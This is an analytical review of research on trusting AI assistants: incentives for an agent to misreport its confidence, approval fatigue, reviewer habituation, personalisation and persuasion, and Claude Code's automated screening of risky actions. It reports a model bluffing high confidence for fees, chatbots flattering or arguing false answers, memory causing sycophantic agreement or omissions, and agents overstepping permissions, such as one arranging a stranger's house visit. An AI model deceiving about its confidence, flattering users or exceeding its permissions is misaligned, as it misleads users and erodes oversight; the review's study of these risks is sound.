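A user could collect less evidence if the assistant told her how likely each action was to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines whether she should believe these estimates if the assistant earns money from being used.

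In the model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent 0.10 to try it, whether or not it succeeds. A finished task is worth 1 to her, and doing it herself always works but takes effort worth 0.50. She should therefore delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent knows whether the task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and it reports high or low confidence. The user learns how the task went only if she delegates it. There are two rounds, and she starts out unsure whether the agent is honest and how able it is.

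Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting can't be a stable outcome. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a report of high confidence to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation for honesty. The agent still bluffs, though less often, when a single failure would end the user's trust.

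They then put gpt-oss-120b in the agent's place and told it the true odds for each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. If an able agent, for which 80% of tasks are easy, bluffed at this rate, it would succeed on 76% of the tasks for which it reported high confidence, so delegating would still be worthwhile. A less able agent, for which only 20% of tasks are easy, would succeed on 36% of them, and the user would do better to ignore the report and do the work herself.

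The effect persisted on real maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. When it stated a confidence of 90% or more, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it. The average gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones also fell, from 0.285 to 0.139, which made its confidence less useful for telling them apart. A sceptical user can't restore that gap by subtracting a few points from every report.

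The experiment is weaker evidence about commercial assistants. The researchers told the model to maximise its fees, called it "strategic" and said its reports need not be true. Few companies would write such a prompt, though training that rewards engagement might have a similar effect. The results do show that a model can estimate its chances accurately and still misreport them, so better calibration alone would not make its reports trustworthy.

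Checking an assistant's stated confidence against its results requires a long record. If an assistant says it is 99% sure each time, thirty straight successes are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. It would take 299 straight successes to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

### Reasons to trust earlier

Few people would use an assistant if they first had to check 149 actions of each kind, and they rarely start out knowing nothing about it. Under a uniform prior, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is wrong more than half the time, which is hard to believe of a product that already works for many other people. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that reflects what is already known, which works like adding earlier results to the user's own.

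The table shows the effect on a user who has seen thirty successes herself. The uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen two actions, one of them an error.

| Earlier evidence counted as | Average failure rate | 95% upper limit | Own successes needed for a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error in 2 actions | 3.1% | 9.2% | 148 |
| 1 error in 20 actions | 2.0% | 5.9% | 130 |
| 1 error in 100 actions | 0.8% | 2.3% | 50 |

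Other users' results can supply this evidence if someone has properly checked them, but a million users who never complained would not count as a million successes. Those results are also better evidence of whether an assistant copies dates correctly than of whether it knows how late a stranger may call at this user's house. If she is unsure how far they apply to her, she can count them as a smaller batch, as in the second row. Even if other users are satisfied, the assistant's idea of success may differ from hers. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that many apparent failures arise this way, in systems that work as built.

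Tests also add to an assistant's record, and they can cover conditions that everyday use seldom reaches. If OpenClaw would have ignored Yue's instruction after compaction as often as the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment did, ten trials on copies of a very large inbox would have had a 97% chance of exposing the problem, which her weeks with the toy inbox did not reveal.

Making an assistant's actions reversible doesn't change how often it fails, but it reduces the harm. If restoring a wrongly archived email takes a minute, then even at the 9.5% limit, fixing mistakes would take less than six seconds per email on average. A user who needs fifteen seconds to check each email would save time by not checking. If the assistant deletes emails permanently and replacing a lost one takes five hours, the average loss at the same limit could be more than 28 minutes per email. The lower figure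 for archiving holds only if the user notices mistakes while she can still undo them.

She can also limit how many actions she permits at once. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m actions all go well after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After thirty successes, that is 76% for the next ten actions and 24% for the next hundred. If earlier evidence counts as one error in 100 actions, the chances rise to 93% and 56%.

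Engineers use this reasoning for machines they can't test for long enough in advance. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that test flights can't show that an airliner will be safe for tens of millions of flights. Together with other evidence about the design, they only need to support flying a small fleet for the first six months. A good record over those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a similar approach for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

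The first stage relies largely on the earlier evidence, so if that evidence is wrong, the first users bear the consequences. Each later stage depends on someone checking the one before. A user who permits ten purchases and doesn't look at them still has only the original thirty successes as evidence for the next stage.

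## Whether experienced users check less or check better

The largest sets of data on whether people stop checking an assistant's work come from programmers, who may use an AI agent for many hours a week and leave a log of what they approved.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. By default it asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on full automatic approval, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does before it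 finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, this change fits the learning account. Anthropic sells the product and cites the finding in arguing against rules that would make people approve every action.

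The same figures could also mean that experienced users check less. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they turn on automatic approval, interrupting becomes their main way to stop the agent, so they may interrupt more often even while watching less closely. Anthropic acknowledges two further explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and some people may turn on automatic approval because the default never suited them.

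Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by reason. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users already had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

Suppose Claude makes ten serious mistakes in 100 turns, and an experienced user interrupts nine of those turns. If eight of the interruptions stop a mistake, two mistakes get through. If only three do, and the user made the other six out of impatience or to take over, seven get through. The log records nine interruptions in both cases. Anthropic would need to know which mistakes nobody caught to tell the two cases apart, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the sessions.

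Data from Anthropic's staff are somewhat better evidence that people can step in less without getting worse results. Between August and December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could easily have missed the same mistakes the users missed.

The most experienced customers are also unusual. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the figures five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People whose early sessions went badly had probably left long before that.

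### Reviewers who approve more

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing the same people over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. The typical agent-written change did not get smaller, and the rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which makes it less likely that better agents explain the rise.

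This is the strongest field evidence for complacency with AI agents, but it still doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed. Size is a crude measure of how hard a change is to review. Reviewers may also have learned which of their early objections were unnecessary, or how to get better work from the agents. If they were approving more good changes, the higher approval rate would be an improvement. They averaged only about 29 reviews each, so the study covers much less experience than Anthropic's.

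*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, meaning errors in work that looked fine. The researchers knew where the errors were. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Counting checks would therefore have overestimated how well they supervised the agent.

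Confidence is also a poor guide to how well people check an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Experience can also teach people shortcuts that usually work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a bug.

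### Knowing the tool and knowing the subject

Experience with an agent is different from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which Claude rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with twelve for an expert. Novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. When a session ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

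The people who delegated most per instruction therefore also got better results, which suggests that people can delegate more without supervising badly. But the link is partly a product of how expertise and success were measured, because Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, and judged success from the same transcripts. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, who averaged fewer than two each, so they can't show whether anyone became a better supervisor with practice.

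Programmers are probably best placed to learn to supervise an agent, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Someone could use a personal assistant every day for a year and still have no way to tell whether its pension advice is right.

### Six months at a university

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who said they used AI for difficult problems was 52% in the first survey, 53% in the second and 74% in the third. The share confident that they could check a solution to a difficult problem rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%.

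People seem to have handed over more of the work while becoming less sure they could check it. That would be a bad combination, but it isn't quite complacency, because losing confidence is a sensible response to discovering that AI solutions are hard to check, and it might make people more careful. In the surveys, the share who used AI to check whether something was correct also rose from 52% to 70%. That could help, but a second AI answer may repeat the mistake in the first.

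These changes are weak evidence of a trend. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, all volunteers, and some people joined or left between surveys. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the last group may have had different abilities. The fall from 86% to 68% is a change from about 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, which could easily have happened by chance, as could the rise in AI use.

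Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could check a solution, but did not test whether they could find an error in one. The respondents also worked on four set problems. In the last survey, 94% of the answers about ChatGPT's solution to the hardest problem expressed confidence that it was correct, but only 48% of respondents solved the problem correctly. The two percentages don't cover the same people, because only those who had used ChatGPT rated its solution.

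### Reliance follows accuracy when people learn the answers

Experiments can test more directly whether people's reliance on an assistant matches its accuracy. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants saw the correct answer after every decision, which is far better feedback than most users get.

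People's decisions to delegate depended most on how accurate they believed the AI to be. In a model that included both this belief and people's confidence in their own ability, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. When people moved to a new task, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous one did not affect their expectations once the model accounted for how accurate they believed it had been.

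People carried part of these beliefs into the next task, so the order of the tasks mattered. Someone who finished the image task believing the AI was right 80% of the time would typically rate it 12 to 16 points higher at the start of travel planning than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was right 40% of the time.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without feedback. In the third experiment, 420 psychology students first answered 30 reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received AI advice on five of the questions. For some students, the AI argued for the correct answer to the first four. For others, it argued for the wrong answer each time. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

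On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's correct answer, which students felt very sure of (95% confident on average). The table shows how many of the students who talked with the AI switched to its wrong answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

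With feedback, students learned within four conversations to discount an assistant that was always wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no statistically significant difference. This supports the learning account, but only where people find out whether the assistant was right.

The 67% also shows how a good record can make a later mistake harder to resist. These students gave up a correct answer on the advice of an AI that had been right every time. Their choice was reasonable, since feedback had just shown them that they were wrong on two of the first four questions, despite having felt sure. An assistant that has been reliable for months would be just as persuasive right after an update made it worse.

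Many students also trusted the AI from the start, whereas the complacency account usually describes trust that builds up through success. In an earlier experiment with feedback, the helpful AI changed the minds of 80% of the students who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record, and 95% by the fourth question. For the AI that was always wrong, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. Many students cut back only when they saw the AI fail.

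In another experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the unhelpful AI as wrong more often than the helpful one. They still followed its advice on the last question about as often (89% compared with 90%). Asking users whether an assistant makes mistakes may therefore reveal little about whether they will act on its next mistake.

All of this happened in one sitting, in conversations that typically lasted about a minute. Jones and colleagues also told the model, GPT-4.5, to argue for its assigned answer and allowed it to make things up. A personal assistant would rarely be wrong four times in a row, so its user would have far fewer mistakes to learn from.

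### Trusting an assistant and checking it anyway

People can trust an assistant and still want to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science and engineering, inspected answers to seven questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

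The students gave one of the two highest trust ratings in 217 of the 392 trials. They chose to keep control in 172 of these (79%), but that includes 26 trials in which they rejected the AI's help altogether. In the other 146 (67% of the 217), they chose to use the AI and check its work.

Trust still had a strong effect. When a student's trust was one point above their own average on the five-point scale, the odds that they would delegate more were about 15 times as high. Delegation also increased during the session, though trust did not. The odds rose by about 22% with each task, which would more than triple them between the first task and the seventh. Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether the students were learning, getting tired or becoming comfortable with the AI, and the estimate is imprecise.

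Promising to check also took no effort in this study. The students were describing what they would do with an imaginary future task, and their choice didn't affect the next one. An actual user has to open the hotel's website and compare the dates, perhaps while tired.

Pyae's survey found no detectable link between trust and checking, and it suggests that some people check out of habit. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, while only 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. One participant wrote of usually trusting the chatbot but added, "i always check the response".

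A habit like this could protect people from complacency, because it doesn't depend on how often the assistant has been right lately. But people who check by habit may not check any harder when the assistant gets worse. The participants did report checking selectively. When asked what they always verified, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. That is roughly what people would do if they had learned where chatbots tend to fail, though the survey can't show whether they caught the errors.

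The survey doesn't rule out a weak link between trust and checking, because it only had enough participants to reliably detect a correlation of 0.23 or stronger. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved from 0.01 to −0.12, the direction expected if trust makes people complacent.

Pyae's results are compatible with those of Chiatti and colleagues, because delegating a task differs from double-checking information. A person may delegate more when she trusts the assistant more, but still check certain things regardless of how much she trusts it. Neither study's participants represent ordinary users well. Three-quarters of Pyae's participants studied or worked in computing or engineering, and 70% were students.

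### A study with planted errors

None of these studies measured which errors people missed over months of use. Anthropic and *Habituation at the Gate* have long records of behaviour but no list of missed errors, while the experiments had known errors but covered only single sessions. To find out whether experienced users check less or check better, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of a personal assistant that people use for months.

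Suppose participants use an assistant for email, appointments, shopping and travel for six months. Researchers occasionally alter its work, for example by changing a date in a draft or booking a hotel for one night too few. The system blocks each altered action, so nobody loses money or misses a meeting if the participant doesn't notice. Participants agree to this at the start, but don't know when the errors will come. The errors range from obvious to silent and from trivial to serious, and they occur both in tasks the assistant usually does well and in tasks it often gets wrong.

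Chiatti and colleagues propose recording how much of a task people hand over, how they inspect the result and whether they take back control after a problem. They have not yet tried this. In the planted-error study, researchers could record whether a participant opened each altered item and whether they then corrected it:

share of errors caught = share opened × share recognised once opened

The table uses invented figures to show why both parts matter. All the rows except the first are about serious planted errors.

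| | Month 1 | Month 6: checks in the right places | Month 6: checks too little | Month 6: looks without noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions opened | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Errors opened | 80% | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| Recognised once opened | 60% | 80% | 60% | 15% |
| Errors caught | 48% | 60% | 12% | 12% |

The last user still opens most items, yet she catches no more serious errors than the user who checks too little.

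Jones and colleagues' results suggest varying the feedback as well. Researchers could tell half the participants within a day about each planted error they missed, and tell the rest only when the study ended. If only the first group improved, that would suggest that people can learn to supervise an assistant but everyday use doesn't teach them enough.

Planted errors could make people more watchful, so researchers should keep them rare and include a comparison group that gets none until the sixth month. Participants should start at different times. Otherwise, an update to the assistant would reach everyone at the same stage, and its effects would look like the effects of experience. Everyone should begin with the same permission settings so that researchers can see who loosens them and when.

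Researchers should also plant errors in requests for permission, such as a request to read the user's contacts to book a train. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions they approve. Similarly, someone might proofread every email her assistant drafts but grant whatever access it requests.

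Recruitment could be difficult. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which tracked people's fact-checking through a browser extension, lost most of its potential participants when they learned they had to install it. Recording checks inside the assistant would avoid the extension but would miss checks made elsewhere, such as phoning the hotel to confirm.

With only 400 people, each given one serious planted error in the first month and another in the sixth, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 50% to 40%. Researchers would need to recruit more than 400 to allow for dropouts, and to run the study separately with programmers and with people who have never written code.

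## Whether a personal manner raises trust beyond accuracy

Over months of use, an assistant builds up a track record and also starts to sound as though it knows the user. It uses her name, remembers her tastes and may copy her writing style. This familiarity may make it seem competent at tasks where it has no track record, so that she trusts it more even though it has not become more reliable.

Some extra trust would be justified. An assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian will choose better restaurants for her, so she is right to rely on it more for that. But its memory of her diet is little evidence that it knows the visa rules for Vietnam. She will also notice at once if it gets her diet wrong, but she may not notice if it gets a visa rule wrong. If the assistant remembers her preferences well, it will therefore seem more reliable than it is on things she can't easily check.

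To test whether a personal manner itself raises trust, researchers have to keep the advice the same and vary only how personally the assistant delivers it. They also have to measure trust separately from what people decide.

### References to a person's job and hobbies

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to approve or reject a budget for an imaginary city. The budget followed experts' advice to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they decided on the budget again.

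The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. For about half the participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and said that it was doing so. Independently of this, about half the participants got a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis.

The plain version, neither personal nor warm, was the most persuasive. Adding either personal references or warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

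Neither feature detectably changed what people decided, and the assistant had considerable influence even without a personal manner. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54–60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it afterward.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to follow it. But neither personal references nor warmth detectably changed those ratings, so there was no sign that personalisation increased reliance by raising trust. They measured trust after the decision, so some people may have rated the assistant highly because they had just followed it.

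The personal references may have failed because they made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Once the researchers controlled for length and readability, neither personal references alone nor warmth alone made a significant difference. The budget had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much.

### Arguments built on a person's circumstances

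Personal details had more effect when they were relevant to the decision. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. Each then discussed the ranking with an AI that argued for the same order or a different one, and ranked the companies again.

The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. In one, the AI matched its style to the participant's personality, for instance by using exclamation marks with an extravert. In the other, it connected its arguments to the participant's age, income, household, work and values. The evidence about the companies stayed the same.

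| | Without personal style | With personal style | Without personal context | With personal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Personal context also roughly doubled the odds that participants moved further towards the AI's ranking. Style matching had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons, but participants barely noticed it, so a more obvious version might have had a larger effect.

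This result comes close to the original worry, because the personal details could not have improved the AI's ranking. Rahman and colleagues assigned the rankings in advance, rotating through all six possible orders regardless of the participant. The AI then explained why the order it was given suited that person's life. It could have told both a young investor and a retired one that the same company was right for someone their age.

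But trust did not rise detectably, and a change of more than about 0.4 standard deviations is unlikely given the data. People who heard the personal arguments felt more influenced but changed their rankings anyway. A company that tracked only trust ratings would have missed the effect.

The effect was also narrower than the change in rankings suggests. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and on average these ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by 27.6 points with personal context and 27.4 without. Participants needed only a slight change of mind to swap two companies that seemed about equally good. As with the flood barrier, there was no right answer, and nobody's money was at stake.

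Relevance is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. A person's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, while their age and income are good reasons to prefer one investment over another. People may sensibly give weight to an argument that considers their circumstances, but an assistant can exploit this by constructing such an argument for any conclusion.

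### Warmth and the decision to check

When questions have right answers, researchers can tell justified reliance from overreliance. *The Decision to Verify*, by the team that ran the flood barrier experiment, asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half its suggestions were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and the researchers tracked which pages they opened.

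Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the answer. Not counting AI tools, 82 participants consulted websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to consult websites when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more checked websites much less. People checked somewhat more when they expected a question to be hard for the chatbot.

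The researchers treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who checked an answer and found it wrong may have reported less trust as a result. The direction of cause is therefore uncertain, though many people probably did arrive with settled habits.

Half the participants got a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = 0.03). The researchers describe this as an indirect effect on reliance, since warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people answered correctly.

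Warmth increased the odds of agreement by nearly as much when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the result for correct answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which would help them when it is right and harm them when it is wrong. One significant result among several comparisons is also weak evidence. The warmth was not tailored to the user either, since a chatbot can call a question amazing without knowing anything about who asked it.

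### Five days and four weeks

All these participants were new to the assistant and used it only once. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who talked to an AI about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five days. The AI had a memory of previous conversations for one group, a profile from a long survey for another, and no information about the participants for a third.

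People rated the AI as more competent with each session. The ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so the AI's knowledge of the user made no detectable difference. People can seldom tell within a day whether relationship advice has worked, so the rise probably came more from familiarity than from results.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the AI's advice than the group whose AI had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI may seem presumptuous if it acts familiar with someone it has just met. But on the first day the memory group's AI had nothing to remember, only instructions to personalise, which may have changed its manner in some other way.

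At the end, the researchers tested whether trust spilled over to an unrelated task. Participants listed alternative uses for a paperclip and earned a small payment for each plausible one. An AI assistant window showed ten plausible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible ones, such as extending a Wi-Fi signal. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more of the impossible suggestions. People whose AI had remembered them accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than people whose AI knew nothing about them, but this comparison was exploratory.

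This is the most direct test of whether being known by an AI makes people trust it on a task where it has no track record, and the result is somewhat reassuring. But it is a weak test of deference, because most people can tell that a paperclip won't slice a loaf of bread, while users often can't tell when a visa rule is wrong. The suggestions were also the same for everyone, so participants may not have connected them with the AI they had been talking to.

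A longer trial also found little effect of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama every weekday for four weeks. They randomly chose whose model could read their earlier chats. People noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access to the chats and 33.0 without it. But memory did not make the model seem more helpful, likeable or engaging, and it shifted people's view of the AI from tool toward friend by only 3 points out of 100.

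The researchers also varied how much the model sought a relationship, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings. Relationship-seeking versions raised self-reported reliance by 2.7 points out of 100 compared with versions that kept their distance. The measure covered acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Even people whose model had no access to their earlier chats rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised.

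No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether people accept more mistakes from an assistant that has spent weeks learning their preferences by handling their email, shopping or travel. Other long studies measure different things. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they used a chatbot with memory, but it concerns companionship. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 students over ten daily sessions and measured how familiar the AI felt rather than how much they relied on it. *Voice Agents* (2026) cites an eighteen-month study of older adults' voice commands that aimed to detect cognitive change.

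The existing experiments therefore don't support a general rule that personalisation causes overreliance, but they can't rule out that it does so over long use. Any early discomfort with being known may fade. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the group with survey profiles started out less willing to take advice than the group without personalisation, but its willingness rose faster and had largely caught up by the fifth day. Someone who has used an assistant for a year will also have seen it get many personal details right.

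Researchers could isolate the effect of manner by giving two groups assistants with the same memory and letting only one group's assistant mention what it remembers. Both assistants would choose vegetarian restaurants for a vegetarian user, but only one would say "since you're vegetarian". After several months, the researchers could plant errors in a kind of task that neither group had seen before and compare how many each group catches.

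### When the assistant gets the person wrong

A personal manner could also lower trust when it ought to fall, because it gives users more chances to notice the assistant's mistakes about them. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the assistant's memory is good, with 5% of remembered details wrong, or poor, with 30% wrong. Then it mentions her love of steak, though she is a vegetarian. The chance that its memory is poor rises from 50% to 86%. She would be right to review its profile of her and check any bookings that depend on that profile, though she has learned little about its knowledge of visas.

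Some evidence suggests that such errors reduce trust. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), 150 participants had an agent with access to personal information they had labelled as sensitive. For 56 of them, the system failed at least once to warn them that one of the agent's messages disclosed sensitive information. These failures were associated with trust ratings 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale.

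The researchers did not assign these failures at random, and their analysis of the link was exploratory. People who labelled more items as sensitive may have had more failures and also been warier from the start. Lower trust is useful only if it leads people to check the right things.

The user also has to notice the error, and some errors are hard to notice because they fit her preferences. Memory can make a model agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that this happened about twice as often with memory as without it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that stored preferences can lead an assistant to leave out information critical to a decision without telling the user. If she asked for short, simple answers, the incomplete answer looks like what she requested.

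An assistant can seem attentive by citing a preference the user never expressed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a test in which an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities. The simulated user didn't accept the suggestion and instead asked when her passport expired. The memory system stored the suggestion as her preference anyway, and when she later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed it without checking. One said its choice was "per your preference for author narration over celebrity reads". A real user who had forgotten the earlier conversation might well have been impressed that the agent seemed to remember what they liked.

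## What keeps trust in line with reliability

Asking for approval before acting is the simplest way to stop people from relying on an assistant more than its record justifies. If the assistant shows a user an audiobook before buying it, she is more likely to catch a preference it invented. This works only as long as people read the requests.

### Approval requests and automatic screening

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval requests. Approving so many requests leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

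The 93% approval rate could mean that people approve by reflex, or that they read every request carefully and 93% of the agent's actions are harmless. Telling these apart would require knowing how many harmful actions users approve, which Anthropic doesn't report. Still, a busy person who has just approved thirteen out of fourteen requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic screening. Claude can read information and edit the user's current project without screening, and the user can review the edits later. A separate AI model judges whether a riskier action could do damage and whether the user authorised it. If the model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. The user hears about blocks only after three in a row or twenty in a session.

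In tests on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the screening wrongly blocked 0.4%. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped while trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Staff had refused or later flagged these 52 actions, so the test leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

Suppose a personal assistant attempts 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and its screening works at these rates but sends whatever it blocks to the user. She reads about twelve requests instead of 1,000, and eight of the twelve are harmful, so they are worth reading carefully. About two harmful actions go ahead unseen. Approving everything by hand would be safer only if she could spot at least nine of the ten harmful requests among the 1,000. Anthropic similarly considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would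 otherwise switch approvals off, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each request carefully.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted, based on either a loosely worded request or the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

### Why permissions from the first day are weakest

A user can easily make the same mistake when she grants a standing permission during onboarding. She knows least about the assistant then, and the permission covers actions that nobody has listed. Wu and colleagues point out that permissions granted at installation suit apps whose needs are clear in advance, whereas an agent often works out what it needs during the task. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had allowed Muse to send messages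 on Marketplace, and Muse used that permission to arrange a visit.

*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, who compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". A standing permission gives the agent access before the user has specified its tasks.

Carelessly granting a standing permission is riskier than carelessly approving a single purchase, because the permission lets through every bad purchase of that kind until someone revokes it. It also removes the approval requests that might have alerted the user.

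People tend to permit too much even when they consider each case. In the permissions study by Wu and colleagues, only 18.7% of participants decided correctly on at least 90% of the data the imaginary assistant asked to share. Even when participants correctly judged that a task didn't need a piece of data, they agreed to share it 38% of the time.

Approval fatigue makes this worse, because the easiest way to stop the requests is to grant a standing permission. Anthropic found that many users had set up blanket rules for convenience while approving actions by hand. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code drops rules known to be dangerously broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code-formatting tool.

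### Previews and limits by kind of action

A preview shows the user the actual email or order instead of a general description of what the assistant may do. To find out when people want this control, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each task from 1 to 5 (*Assistant or Actor?*).

| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
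|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

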